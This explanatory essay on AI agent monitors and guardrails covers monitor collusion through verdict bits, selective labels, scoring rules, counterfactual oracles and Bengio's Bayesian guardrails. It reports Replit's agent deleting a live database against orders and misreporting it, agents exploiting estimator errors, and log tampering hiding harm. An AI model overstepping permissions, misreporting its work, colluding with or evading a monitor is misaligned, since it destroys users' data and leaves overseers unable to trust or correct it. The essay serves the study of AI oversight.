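A cap on resubmissions limits selection but makes false alarms more disruptive. If one block ended the session, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent would wrongly end about 55 per cent of sessions with 200 checked actions, assuming its errors are independent. Allowing a few retries avoids most of this but permits a bit or two of selection per action. Stopping at the cap and asking a human, as Claude Code does, is safer than letting the agent start a new session with more retries.

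Erasing the monitor's memory between cases makes it harder for the monitor to send a long message across many verdicts, but also makes it worse at noticing harm that an agent spreads over many innocent-looking steps. A company can restore some of that ability by including the agent's earlier actions in each new case, but those records may show which actions the monitor blocked, letting it see its past verdicts again. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the output of its tools from what the monitor reads, so that neither the agent nor a hostile web page can talk the monitor into a bad decision. This also leaves a colluding agent fewer ways to tell the monitor what to send. Without that text, though, the monitor sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up or made up the name of a job it wants to delete.

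Pooled reporting reduces the information that reaches people. If engineers see only the number of blocks per day, the count for a day with 10,000 verdicts gives them at most 13.3 bits, compared with 808 for the individual verdicts at a 1 per cent flag rate. They also can't see which actions were blocked, so the count is a poor tool for investigation. Pooling doesn't limit what a colluding agent learns from vetoes, because each veto applies to a particular command and the agent can see whether that command ran.

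### Linked verdicts

The total matters only to the extent that someone can combine the verdicts. Suppose the ten million verdicts are split across 100,000 sessions of 100 each, and no agent or person sees more than one session. Each reader then gets about 8 bits, which by the doubling rule can multiply the risk of a particular harm by at most 256. A harm that would otherwise happen once in a million sessions could then happen about once in 3,900. That increase is serious but limited. If the agents share a log or work on the same project for weeks, the limit quickly disappears. At 20 bits, the rule no longer limits the risk of the same one-in-a-million harm, and a monitor with a 1 per cent flag rate reaches 20 bits after about 250 verdicts.

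The verdicts also add up only if they serve a common purpose. A monitor whose reward is truly episodic gains nothing by starting a message it will never finish, so even a long series of its verdicts is no more dangerous than the individual verdicts. If a single model has lasting aims, the whole series counts as one output. Dividing the work among several models reduces each one's share, but some of them will judge less well than the best available model, and similar training may have given them similar aims. When companies buy monitors from the same few developers, it would be unwise to assume without evidence that the verdicts are independent.

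## What question the verdict answers and how truth is rewarded

An episodic reward removes a monitor's incentive to link its verdicts, but someone still has to decide which verdicts to reward. That depends on whether "unsafe" means that the action breaks a written rule, that the agent intends harm, or that harm will follow. The same action can be unsafe in one of these senses but not in another.

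### Three meanings of "unsafe"

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, even though the customer had told it many times to change nothing without permission. Nobody had attacked or tricked the agent, and its task seemed to call for a change to the database. A monitor asked about rules or about harm should have answered "unsafe", but one asked about intent would have had good grounds for "safe". If the database had been an abandoned copy, deleting it would still have broken the rule but harmed nobody.

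In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the incident offline in two versions. In both, an agent had to fix a bug during a freeze on changes, but the project's tests ran on the live database in the first version and on a temporary one in the second. Current models wiped the live data in about half of their attempts at the first version, and no data was lost in 15 attempts at the second. Running the tests was reasonable in both versions, so a monitor given only the command could not have predicted whether it would cause harm. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that the researchers collected, 62 had no attacker. In those cases the agents were doing what their tasks asked and missed an ordinary hazard, so a monitor that looks only for malice would find little to flag.

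A model can also act on bad intent without having any effect. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models plainly unethical workplace requests, such as excluding single mothers from a hiring process. An AI judge classed 14,499 of the responses as harmful compliance, but when the researchers replayed the stored commands in a simulated organisation, only 74 per cent of these responses changed anything. For example, a command to filter candidates by a field that doesn't exist shows a discriminatory purpose but excludes nobody.

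The rule question is the easiest to settle afterwards, because a program or a person can compare the proposal with the rule even if the action never ran. But some rules depend on facts outside the command, such as which database the tests use.

No later event establishes what an agent intended. The agent's own account is weak evidence, and Wang and colleagues point out that Replit's agent misreported what it had done. Human readers can judge intent from the record, but their judgments are also interpretations. One of the benchmark's authors agreed with the AI judge about whether a response was harmful for 89 per cent of 83 Portuguese responses. The most reliable labels come from tests in which experimenters instruct an agent to do harm, though an agent following such instructions may not behave like one with harmful aims of its own.

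Harm can in principle be observed if someone decides in advance what counts as harm and how long to wait for it. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) compares snapshots of an agent's environment from before and after the agent recovers from an error. It counts buying the wrong product as harm, but not leaving it in the shopping cart. Even with definitions this concrete, labellers agreed in only 169 of 200 cases on whether a harmful action had occurred.

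### The outcomes that blocking hides

If a monitor blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have done harm. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) had this problem when they compared an algorithm with judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. The algorithm might recommend releasing people whom the judges had jailed, and the records don't show what those people would have done if released.

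The outcomes of allowed actions alone can't show whether a monitor is excellent or worthless. Suppose a monitor allows 9,900 actions, of which 10 turn out to be bad, and blocks 100. If all 100 blocked actions were bad, its catch rate is 91 per cent and its false-alarm rate is zero. If none were bad, its catch rate is zero and its false-alarm rate is 1 per cent.

Collecting more records of this kind doesn't help. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that even unlimited data from the same process can leave the risk of the largest errors unresolved. We can calculate a range, given an assumption about how far the hidden cases differ from the visible ones. If half of the visible cases turn out badly, and the odds for similar hidden cases may differ by up to a factor of two in either direction, then between a third and two thirds of the hidden cases would turn out badly. The data can't establish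 that factor of two, so whoever assumes it has to defend it on other grounds.

Revealing a few well-chosen outcomes narrows the range considerably. In loan records where Mansouri had masked known repayments, recovering about 16 per cent of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61 per cent of the ambiguity, compared with 16 per cent when the outcomes were picked at random. But the method requires every kind of case to have some chance of being observed, and under a monitor with a fixed threshold, actions above the threshold have none.

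*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called *contraction*, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Researchers start with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, whose outcomes are known. They let the algorithm jail the riskiest of these until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, then compare how many of the remaining defendants fail to appear with how many of the stricter judge's do. A company could do something similar by sending a random share of its agents' actions to a more permissive monitor. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related recommendation to record what happens under the most permissive check that is still safe and use those records to evaluate stricter ones. Neither approach provides information about actions that even the permissive monitor blocks, which are likely to include the most alarming ones.

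Training a monitor only on the outcomes of actions it allowed can make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every loan applicant would repay, but the lender's model accepts only one type of applicant, a tenth of the total. With complete data, retraining would move this simple model to a setting that favours neither type. With data only from accepted applicants, retraining pushes it as far as possible towards the type it already accepts, and it keeps rejecting the other 90 per cent. A monitor that blocks every database deletion would likewise never see a harmless one. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same problem for any AI gate that decides what gets executed, and suggests giving every candidate some minimum chance of running. That is reasonable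 for actions the company can undo, but few companies would let even one in a hundred suspect database deletions run to keep their training data balanced.

### Paying for honest probabilities

If the right answer becomes known, the monitor's expected reward should be highest when it reports honestly. A *scoring rule* turns a reported probability and an outcome into a penalty. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines a rule as *proper* if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

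The squared-error rule is strictly proper. Its penalty is (*x* − *o*)², where *o* is the reported probability and *x* is 1 if harm follows and 0 if it doesn't. If an action's true probability of harm is 0.2, the penalties are as follows.

| Reported probability | Penalty if harm follows | Penalty if no harm follows | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
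| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

If *p* is the true probability, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (o − p)².

The monitor can't change the first term, which reflects how unpredictable the action is. The second is zero only if the report equals *p*. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between report and outcome isn't proper. Its average here would be 0.2 + 0.6*o*, which is lowest at *o* = 0. The monitor would likewise minimize its average penalty by reporting any other risk below one half as zero.

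Short answers add little to the average penalty under the squared-error rule. Rounding to a whole-number score from 0 to 100 adds at most 0.000025, and a scale with only five evenly spaced levels adds at most 0.016. The rule is weaker on rare disasters, where monitors need it most. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying a company's records, reporting zero adds only a millionth to the average penalty. A logarithmic rule, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper and makes the penalty infinite if harm follows a report of zero.

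### When the verdict changes the answer

These rules reward honesty only if the report doesn't affect the outcome, and a monitor's report is supposed to affect it. Suppose a company blocks any action that its monitor scores at 0.8 or more, and an agent proposes one that has a 0.9 chance of doing harm. If the monitor reports 0.9, the company blocks the action, no harm follows, and the squared-error penalty is 0.81. If the monitor reports 0.79, the action runs and the average penalty is about 0.10, so the rule rewards the monitor for letting a dangerous action through.

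Filling in the missing outcome differently creates other problems. If every blocked action counts as harmful, the monitor can report 1 every time and never be penalized. If blocked actions go unscored, it can also avoid every penalty by blocking everything. The company might fix this by giving a reward of 1 minus the penalty, but then only allowed actions are rewarded, and the monitor does best by allowing them all.

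This difficulty extends beyond squared error. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for any strictly proper rule there are situations in which the forecast with the highest expected score differs from what the forecaster would believe after making it, even when exactly one forecast would match the resulting belief. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes a version closer to monitoring, in which an expert's report determines which action someone takes and the expert is scored only on that action.

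Armstrong and O'Rourke have a test for questions that avoid the problem. Let the list of permitted answers *L* include a blank answer, ∅, which means that the oracle outputs nothing. A question is *top answer preserving* if

arg max E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = arg max E(R(o′)),

where each side picks the answer *o′* in *L* with the highest expected reward. In other words, the best answer when the oracle stays silent must still be the best answer when people can read it.

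Assume that an action runs when the monitor is silent. For a harmless action, the question "Is this action harmful?" passes the test, because "harmless" is correct if the monitor is silent and stays correct if the monitor says it. The question fails for a harmful action. "Harmful" would be correct if the monitor were silent, but giving that answer gets the action blocked, so no harm follows. "Harmless" is also wrong, because the action then runs and does harm. If an action is certain to do harm, later events will therefore confirm neither answer, and a monitor rewarded only for confirmed answers has no reason to prefer one over the other.

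What happens after a block depends mostly on what the agent does next, which isn't what the monitor was judging. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) describes a defence that blocked 13 unauthorised actions in one experiment. In 12 of these runs, the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. The defence also blocked nine authorised actions, and the user lost the intended result every time. A block can even cause the damage the monitor predicted, as it did when a monitor interrupted the repair of the orders table halfway.

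It helps to ask the monitor a question whose answer doesn't depend on its verdict, such as "Would harm follow if this action ran without a monitor?" Most questions about rules and intent also meet this condition, since the action is proposed before the monitor sees it. But when the monitor blocks an action, its answer to the harm question can be scored only if somebody finds out what the action would have done.

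### Rewarding only hidden answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* is designed for questions whose answers change when people read them. The oracle gives its answer, and a random draw then decides whether to hide it. Usually the answer stays visible. The oracle is shut down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote. In a few cases nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true result and scores the oracle against it. The reward is

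R = I_E × S(F, o),

where *I_E* is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the answer, and *S* is a proper scoring rule, here written as a reward to maximise. Manipulating readers earns nothing, because an answer with readers has no reward attached. The oracle does best by predicting *F* for the case in which nobody sees its prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction was hidden, company number *i* earned 26 − *i*. When it was public, the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the prediction, because investors and customers reacted to the forecast. For example, if a company would have earned 6 and the oracle publicly predicted 6, it earned 7.8. The network learned only from hidden cases, and its error fell to zero in those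 cases but not in public ones. Under the experiment's formula, a perfectly trained oracle's public predictions would always be too low, because each company would earn 1.3 times its predicted profit.

That gap is intended. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions could predict 10.5 for the same company and be exactly right, since 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. But the prediction itself would have raised the profit. The experiment shows that a simple network learns the hidden-case answer from the reward. As with episodic reward, it is still an open question what goals a capable system would learn.

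A company can easily hide a monitor's verdict, but it still has to decide what to do with the suspect action. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of the question "will this medical treatment work", which gets a useful answer only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. The equivalent in monitoring would be to run the command that may destroy the database.

Passing hidden cases to a second monitor changes the question the first monitor answers. If the second monitor blocks the dangerous actions, little harm occurs in hidden cases, and the first monitor learns to report that dangerous actions are low-risk. A human reviewer who steps in would have the same effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer, for essentially this reason.

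The company can instead keep the real action on hold and score the hidden verdict against a substitute, such as a replay in a copy of the system or an expert's finding. One commenter on *Contest* wondered whether the counterfactual oracle was a roundabout form of supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers. For monitors, the two methods are similar. A company could label past actions, train the monitor on them, and attach no reward to its live verdicts. The monitor's quality would then depend on the quality of the labels.

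### Replays and investigators

Replay is fairly cheap. AI agents used by Wang and colleagues built replications for $3.28 each, and 89 per cent of the 108 they attempted reproduced the reported harm. At that price, replaying 100 blocked actions a day would cost about $120,000 a year, though a company's own systems could be much harder to copy than a publicly reported incident. A single harmless rerun proves little, because agents behave differently from run to run. Even if 15 reruns all end without harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 20 per cent.

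Zhao and colleagues tested how well replay predicts what happens when a blocked agent is allowed to try again. Using 7,200 recorded runs, they restored saved states from just before each block and let the agent continue. For one threshold, they could tell from the records alone only that the rate of harm was between 10 and 45 per cent. The reruns gave 15.8 per cent, and runs with the blocking in place gave 16.5. The reruns took about half as many calls to the agent as a direct test would have needed. The close match is good evidence that restoring a saved state works, but it doesn't show that a sandbox (an isolated test environment) predicts harm in a real company, because both sets of runs took place in a sandbox and "harm" meant breaking one of four written rules.

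An exact replay needs a system that always responds the same way and can be restored to an earlier state. *ReplayRCA* (2026) checks this by repeating every recorded action and confirming that each response matches byte for byte. Customers, banks and other people's servers can't be restored like that, so a replay tends to miss harm outside the company. A simulated organisation can also record harm that didn't happen. Bonás and colleagues' simulator recorded some deletions of files that had never existed. A replay of one step also covers only that step. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues gave agents sandbox-verified predictions for the next action, and the agents still broke safety rules later in their tasks.

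Where replay is impossible, a company can ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, often because doctors had withdrawn life support. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery. Models trained to match the experts more closely generally became less accurate on patients whose outcomes were known. An older shortcut, counting every patient with an unknown outcome as one who would not have recovered, mostly taught models to predict when doctors would withdraw life support. Similarly, counting every blocked action as a prevented disaster would teach a monitor to predict its own blocks.

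A monitor rewarded for matching experts learns to predict their conclusions, including their shared mistakes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using experts' decisions as labels where they consistently agree, but only if there is reason to think the agreement comes from expertise. Security engineers, for example, might agree that a command is dangerous only because none of them has used it. Experts should at least reach their conclusions before seeing the monitor's verdict, or the monitor could be rewarded for persuading them.

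Comparisons can reduce the number of investigations. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that an oracle choosing a research project to fund could be judged against a second project picked at random. Similarly, a company could ask the monitor which of the day's 100 blocked actions would have done the most harm, investigate that one and another picked at random, and reward the monitor if its choice would have done more harm. The monitor does best by naming the worst action, and the company needs only two investigations a day. A ranking still doesn't show whether even the worst action would have done any harm.

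## Monitors that estimate the probability of harm

To decide whether to block an action, a company needs an estimate of how likely it is to do harm. Knowing which of a day's blocked actions looks worst doesn't provide that estimate. A *guardrail* is a check that blocks an action when the estimate is too high. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several groups of co-authors have made the most developed proposal for a monitor that would supply the estimate. They published a set of mathematical bounds in 2024 and have since designed a new kind of AI system to make the estimate.

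### A committee of theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of how the world works. The theories fit the evidence equally well and one of them is correct, but nobody knows which. When someone proposes an action, each member estimates the probability that it will do harm. The committee could average the estimates, but if the member with the correct theory is in a small minority, the average may be far too low. Using the highest estimate avoids this, because it can't be lower than the correct member's. But it also lets any member with an implausible theory block an action, so the method takes into account how plausible each theory is.

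The measure of plausibility is the theory's *posterior*, its probability in the light of the data. By Bayes' rule,

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ),

where τ is a theory, D is the data, P(τ) is the theory's *prior* (its probability before any data), and P(D | τ) is how probable the data are if the theory is true.

Suppose a coding agent tries to delete the database "orders_old", and its monitor starts with three equally likely theories: the database is an abandoned copy, the accounts department uses it occasionally and has a backup, or the department uses it and has no backup. Compared with the third theory, the server's records are six times as probable under the first and three times as probable under the second. The posterior probabilities are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

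| Theory about "orders_old" | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior × harm | Posterior ÷ (itself + all likelier theories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 1 |
| Backed up | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.33 |
| In use, no backup | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.060 | 0.1 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.081, so a company with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the deletion. But if the accounts department does depend on the database, the probability of harm is 0.6, and the company would not know it.

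### Two bounds on the true risk

Bengio and colleagues look for an upper bound on the true probability of harm. Their simpler rule, Proposition 3.3, finds the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, then reports that theory's harm probability. In the example, the "in use" theory has the largest product, so the monitor reports 0.6 and the company blocks the deletion.

After enough observations, the true theory has the highest posterior, because data tend to fit the theory that generated them better than they fit others. A false theory can then have a larger product only if it predicts more harm than the true theory does, so the report may be too high but not too low. This holds only if the monitor's list includes the true theory with a prior above zero and no two theories on the list make identical predictions. If the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates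 on the closest theories available, and their estimates of harm may be too low.

The proposition doesn't specify how many observations are enough, so a company can't tell whether it has enough. The proposition also assumes that the observations are independent draws from a source that never changes. An AI agent's observations don't fit this assumption, because its actions affect what it observes later.

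Proposition 4.5 does not assume independence. The monitor keeps every theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all likelier ones (the last column of the table). It then reports the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps. At α = 0.2 it keeps "abandoned" and "backed up" and reports 0.05. At α = 0.05 it keeps all three and reports 0.6. With a threshold of 0.1, the monitor blocks the deletion only at the more cautious setting, α = 0.05. At α = 0.2 it reports less risk than simple averaging did, so a badly chosen α can leave the company worse protected than having no special rule.

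The guarantee holds for any α smaller than δ × P(τ\*), where P(τ\*) is the prior probability of the true theory and δ is the chance of failure the company will accept. With probability at least 1 − δ, the monitor's report is at least as high as the true probability of harm for every action at every step, however long the monitor runs.

It works because bad luck seldom lowers the true theory's posterior by very much. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price is one divided by that posterior. Bayes' rule implies that the price does not rise on average. The chance that it ever rises twentyfold is therefore at most one in twenty. If the chance were higher, anyone could expect to profit by buying the share and waiting to sell at twenty times the original price.

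In the example each theory has a prior of one third, so the guarantee is about 85 per cent for α = 0.05 but only 40 per cent for α = 0.2. Proposition 4.3 in the same paper gives a weaker bound, which considers every theory, however improbable, and divides the largest product by δ × P(τ\*). For the 85 per cent guarantee this bound is 0.06 ÷ 0.05, or 1.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

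In practice, nobody knows the prior probability of the true theory, and it could be tiny. Bengio's later work favours a prior that halves with each extra bit needed to describe a theory. A true theory 100 bits long would then start at about 10⁻³⁰, and a 90 per cent guarantee would require an α of about 10⁻³¹. A monitor that keeps theories that improbable will probably find at least one that predicts disaster for almost any action.

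The 2024 paper lists this excess caution as its first open problem. More data may not fix it, since a simple theory can fit all the monitor's data and still predict disaster from an action that nobody has tried. If the guardrail then blocks the action, nobody finds out that the theory was wrong. The paper suggests having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. For example, an engineer could delete a few carefully chosen old databases by hand, which would provide evidence against theories in which every such deletion is a catastrophe.

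### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a *bandit*, a simulated slot machine, that had 10 arms and could explode. Each arm had a known set of features, and a hidden list determined which of the ten possible features paid out. An arm's payout was the number of its features on the list, plus random noise that averaged zero. The agent initially considered all 1,024 possible lists equally likely and updated its beliefs after each payout.

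If a single payout exceeded a fixed limit, the machine exploded and the episode ended. Otherwise, the episode ended after 25 steps or when the guardrail had rejected all ten arms. The agent preferred arms with high expected payouts, so it tended to choose the dangerous ones, much as the pursuit of profit can conflict with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails at several thresholds.

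| Guardrail | What it compares with the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true probability of an explosion | Almost no deaths at strict thresholds |
| Average | The average over all theories | No deaths at strict thresholds; frequent deaths at looser ones, generally with less reward than "cheating" |
| Proposition 3.3 | The estimate of the theory with the largest product | Very cautious, like Proposition 4.5 with a low α |
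| Proposition 4.5 | The highest estimate among the theories it keeps | Few deaths and little reward with α near 0; frequent deaths with α near 1 |

With middling values of α, Proposition 4.5 did about as well as averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. It let the researchers choose how much reward to give up for safety, but it wasn't clearly better overall. A high α brought more reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 0.1, explosions came so early that they began to reduce the reward too.

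At that threshold, even the cheating guardrail often failed, although it had access to the true risk of every action. If each of 25 actions has a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93 per cent. Keeping the risk for the whole episode at 1 per cent would require a threshold of about 0.0004. An agent that takes thousands of actions would need a far lower threshold or a separate limit on its total risk.

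The researchers also checked how often the report from Proposition 4.5 was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the proposition guarantees. But when an action's true explosion risk was one half, a large α usually made the report too low. The good overall record came from the less dangerous actions, and a monitor that is reliable mainly for safe actions isn't much use. A 90 per cent guarantee in this game requires an α below 0.0001, which is probably at the end of the range where the guardrail rejected almost everything.

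A computer can calculate 1,024 posteriors exactly, but not the posterior of every theory about a company's servers, staff and customers. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posteriors, which would be slow to train but fast to use. They add that finding the set of theories for Proposition 4.5 is much harder than estimating the posteriors. The guarantees apply only to exact posteriors, so the monitor would need a safety margin for the network's errors, and nobody has shown how large that margin should be.

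The agent might learn to exploit those errors. Suppose the estimator wrongly clears one in 1,000 versions of a harmful plan. An agent that picks one version at random will almost always fail, but an agent that can test 1,000 random versions on a copy of the estimator has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes. The 2024 paper leaves open how to prevent this.

### Harm that happened and harm on record

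Even a monitor that computes exact posteriors could learn the wrong meaning of "harm". Suppose it learns from a company's incident log. The correct theory predicts when an action destroys data, and a rival theory predicts when the log will contain an entry about destroyed data. As long as the log is accurate, both theories make the same predictions. Every observation then changes their posteriors by the same factor, so the odds between them never move from the prior odds, however much data the monitor sees.

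The theories give different predictions once an agent proposes to switch off the log and then delete a database. The probability of harm might be 0.9 under the "happened" theory and near zero under the "on record" theory. If their posteriors are equal, the average is about 0.45, and a company with a lenient threshold might let the action through. A monitor that uses Proposition 4.5 and keeps both theories reports 0.9. Bengio and colleagues show that as α approaches zero, the probability that the monitor keeps both theories approaches 1, provided the log hasn't failed yet. If the correct theory counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can therefore try to prevent the first tampering.

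It may not prevent the next one. Suppose the first case gets through, the data are gone, and the log shows no incident. The "on record" theory predicted an empty log, while the "happened" theory assigned it a probability of 10 per cent, so the odds shift tenfold in favour of the "on record" theory, which is wrong. After a second failure the odds are 100 to 1, and a monitor with α = 0.05 drops the correct theory. Proposition 4.5 doesn't rule this out, because the log's entries no longer come from the process that the correct theory describes.

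This can happen without tampering. Replit's agent misreported what it had done to a customer's database, and a company that fills its incident log from its agents' reports would train its monitor to predict those reports, including any false ones.

### A guardrail that has no goals

The bounds assume that the monitor reports its true estimates, which a system with its own goals might not do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a system with no goals of its own, called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

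As a guardrail, it would work out the plausible meanings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that the agent's action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability is above a threshold. Suppose the rule is "Don't delete customer data", and the agent wants to delete a table of orders with the names removed. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the rule covers such tables, a company with a 10 per cent threshold would block the deletion. This is sensible for a rule with a few plausible meanings, but a vague rule with dozens could lead the guardrail to block nearly everything.

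According to the Scientist AI plan, an AI system needs three properties to pose the kind of danger the plan addresses: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. A few-bit oracle can do very little except answer, but it may have any goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, limit the ability to act, and remove the goals. Under the plan's reasoning, removing any one of the three would prevent most of the danger, but Scientist AI restricts two in case one restriction fails.

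They also argue that an ideal predictor can't choose an answer for the effects it would have, because each question has only one correct probability given the prior and the data. If this is right, counting the bits in a score greatly overstates an honest predictor's influence.

The plan discusses two exceptions. If a question assumes something impossible, every probability is equally valid, so the guardrail should reject questions with impossible or extremely improbable premises. Some predictions make themselves true, so a question can have several correct answers. The plan's remedy, similar to the counterfactual oracle, is to ask what would happen if nobody acted on the answer.

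A hidden goal might still enter one of the system's theories. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a theory takes more bits to describe. Ten extra bits make its prior probability 1,024 times smaller, and an elaborate goal would need many more. This is a good reason to doubt such theories, but the penalty doesn't apply to the neural network that does the estimating. For the network, Bengio and colleagues rely on a less precise argument, that predicting well will leave it no computing power to spare for plotting.

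In the short term, they would fine-tune an existing language model to produce brief explanations and risk estimates. In the long term, they would train a new system from scratch, because existing models have learned to imitate and please people. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that training a model to please makes it "care" about the consequences of its own outputs. A guardrail made from such a model may have the fault it is supposed to detect.

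To deal with agents that learn the estimator's errors, the plan requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, and proposes extra training during use to counter particular attacks. Neither measure guarantees that the guardrail will find its own weak points before the agent does.

### Training without regard to consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for the long-term version. The most distinctive ones are about the training data and what training may reward.

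Before training, a process called *contextualization* would separate facts from claims. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something. If a coding agent writes "orders_old is an abandoned copy", the record states that the agent wrote this at a certain time. The predictor has to estimate separately whether the database really is abandoned. This would help a monitor considerably, since an agent couldn't make an action look safe just by writing that it was. It should also weaken attacks that hide instructions in documents, because the predictor would treat the instructions as something that somebody wrote.

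No finished method for contextualization exists. The paper gives requirements but no algorithm, and any algorithm would have to work on an enormous amount of text in which facts and claims are thoroughly mixed. Most of that text will be treated as claims, so the predictor will get little direct practice in judging what is true. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn anyway, because one fact can explain many separate claims. For example, a drug's real side effects would explain why patients, doctors and regulators in different countries all report the same symptoms. They say this assumption needs testing.

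The other requirement is *consequence-invariant* training, in which nothing may reward or select a predictor for the effects of using its answers. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own output. But if a company ran two versions of a monitor for a month and kept the one with fewer incidents, it would break the rule by selecting a monitor for its effects. The company could still add the month's events to the data for a later predictor, as ordinary records.

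That is stricter than the counterfactual oracle's rule of rewarding accuracy only in hidden cases. It also forbids something most developers would consider good engineering.

The formal definition relies on symmetry. If two futures share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, training must treat them alike. The paper's example is a number that moves one step left or right at a time, where the predictor's published forecast affects the odds of each direction. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper doesn't analyse. The paper also notes that the requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

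### Comparing an action with doing nothing

The 2024 guardrails compare the probability of harm itself with a threshold. The 2026 version asks how much an output would increase the risk compared with withholding it. It measures the increase in log-odds:

Δ = max(0, logit P(H | output released) − logit P(H | output withheld)),

where H is the harm and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The guardrail withholds the output when Δ reaches a limit θ. The same comparison works for an agent's actions, with "run the command" in place of "release the output".

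Both probabilities describe what would happen under a stated choice, so the guardrail's decision doesn't make either estimate wrong. Comparing them also prevents one kind of false alarm. If a server is already failing and will probably lose data whatever anyone does, a simple threshold would block every command, including harmless ones. The new rule allows commands that don't add to the danger.

The log-odds scale has an odd effect, though. Suppose that θ is 0.69, which corresponds to a doubling of the odds.

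| State of the server | Risk if withheld | Risk if run | Added risk | Δ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 2.31 | Withhold |
| Failing | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.41 | Run |

The guardrail blocks the command on the healthy server and allows the one on the failing server, even though the second command adds eleven times as much risk. Being strict about small risks makes sense for catastrophes that should almost never happen. For ordinary losses, a company would probably want to weigh the added risk against what the command is worth.

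The rule also assumes that withholding an action is safe. If an agent has already deleted a damaged orders table and only has to rename the replacement, withholding the rename leaves the database without a table under the expected name. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis and that a guardrail for agents needs a cautious default action.

Small increases can also add up. If 1,000 actions each raise the log-odds by 0.01 and the increases add, the total is 10. That raises a risk of one in a million to about 2 per cent, even though no single action comes near the limit. The paper therefore sets a second limit for the whole period of use. It assumes that an ideal predictor's guardrail would stay within this limit, and leaves developers to prove that their own systems do too.

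### What the safety theorem proves

Training could produce a dangerous predictor by accident, even if nothing rewards danger. The paper counts a predictor as dangerous if using it, with its own guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of a chosen harm above the overall limit. Theorem 5.26 bounds the probability of ending up with one at any stage of training:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Both quantities depend on sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by their *training loss*, which measures how far each one is from the ideal posterior. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. *C* is the largest factor by which training increases the share in any band. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

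The proof takes only a few lines, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that *C* and *R* are small. The paper measures neither number and says that neither can be computed directly in practice. It assumes that *C* is finite, but *C* could still be very large. If *C* were a billion in the example, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

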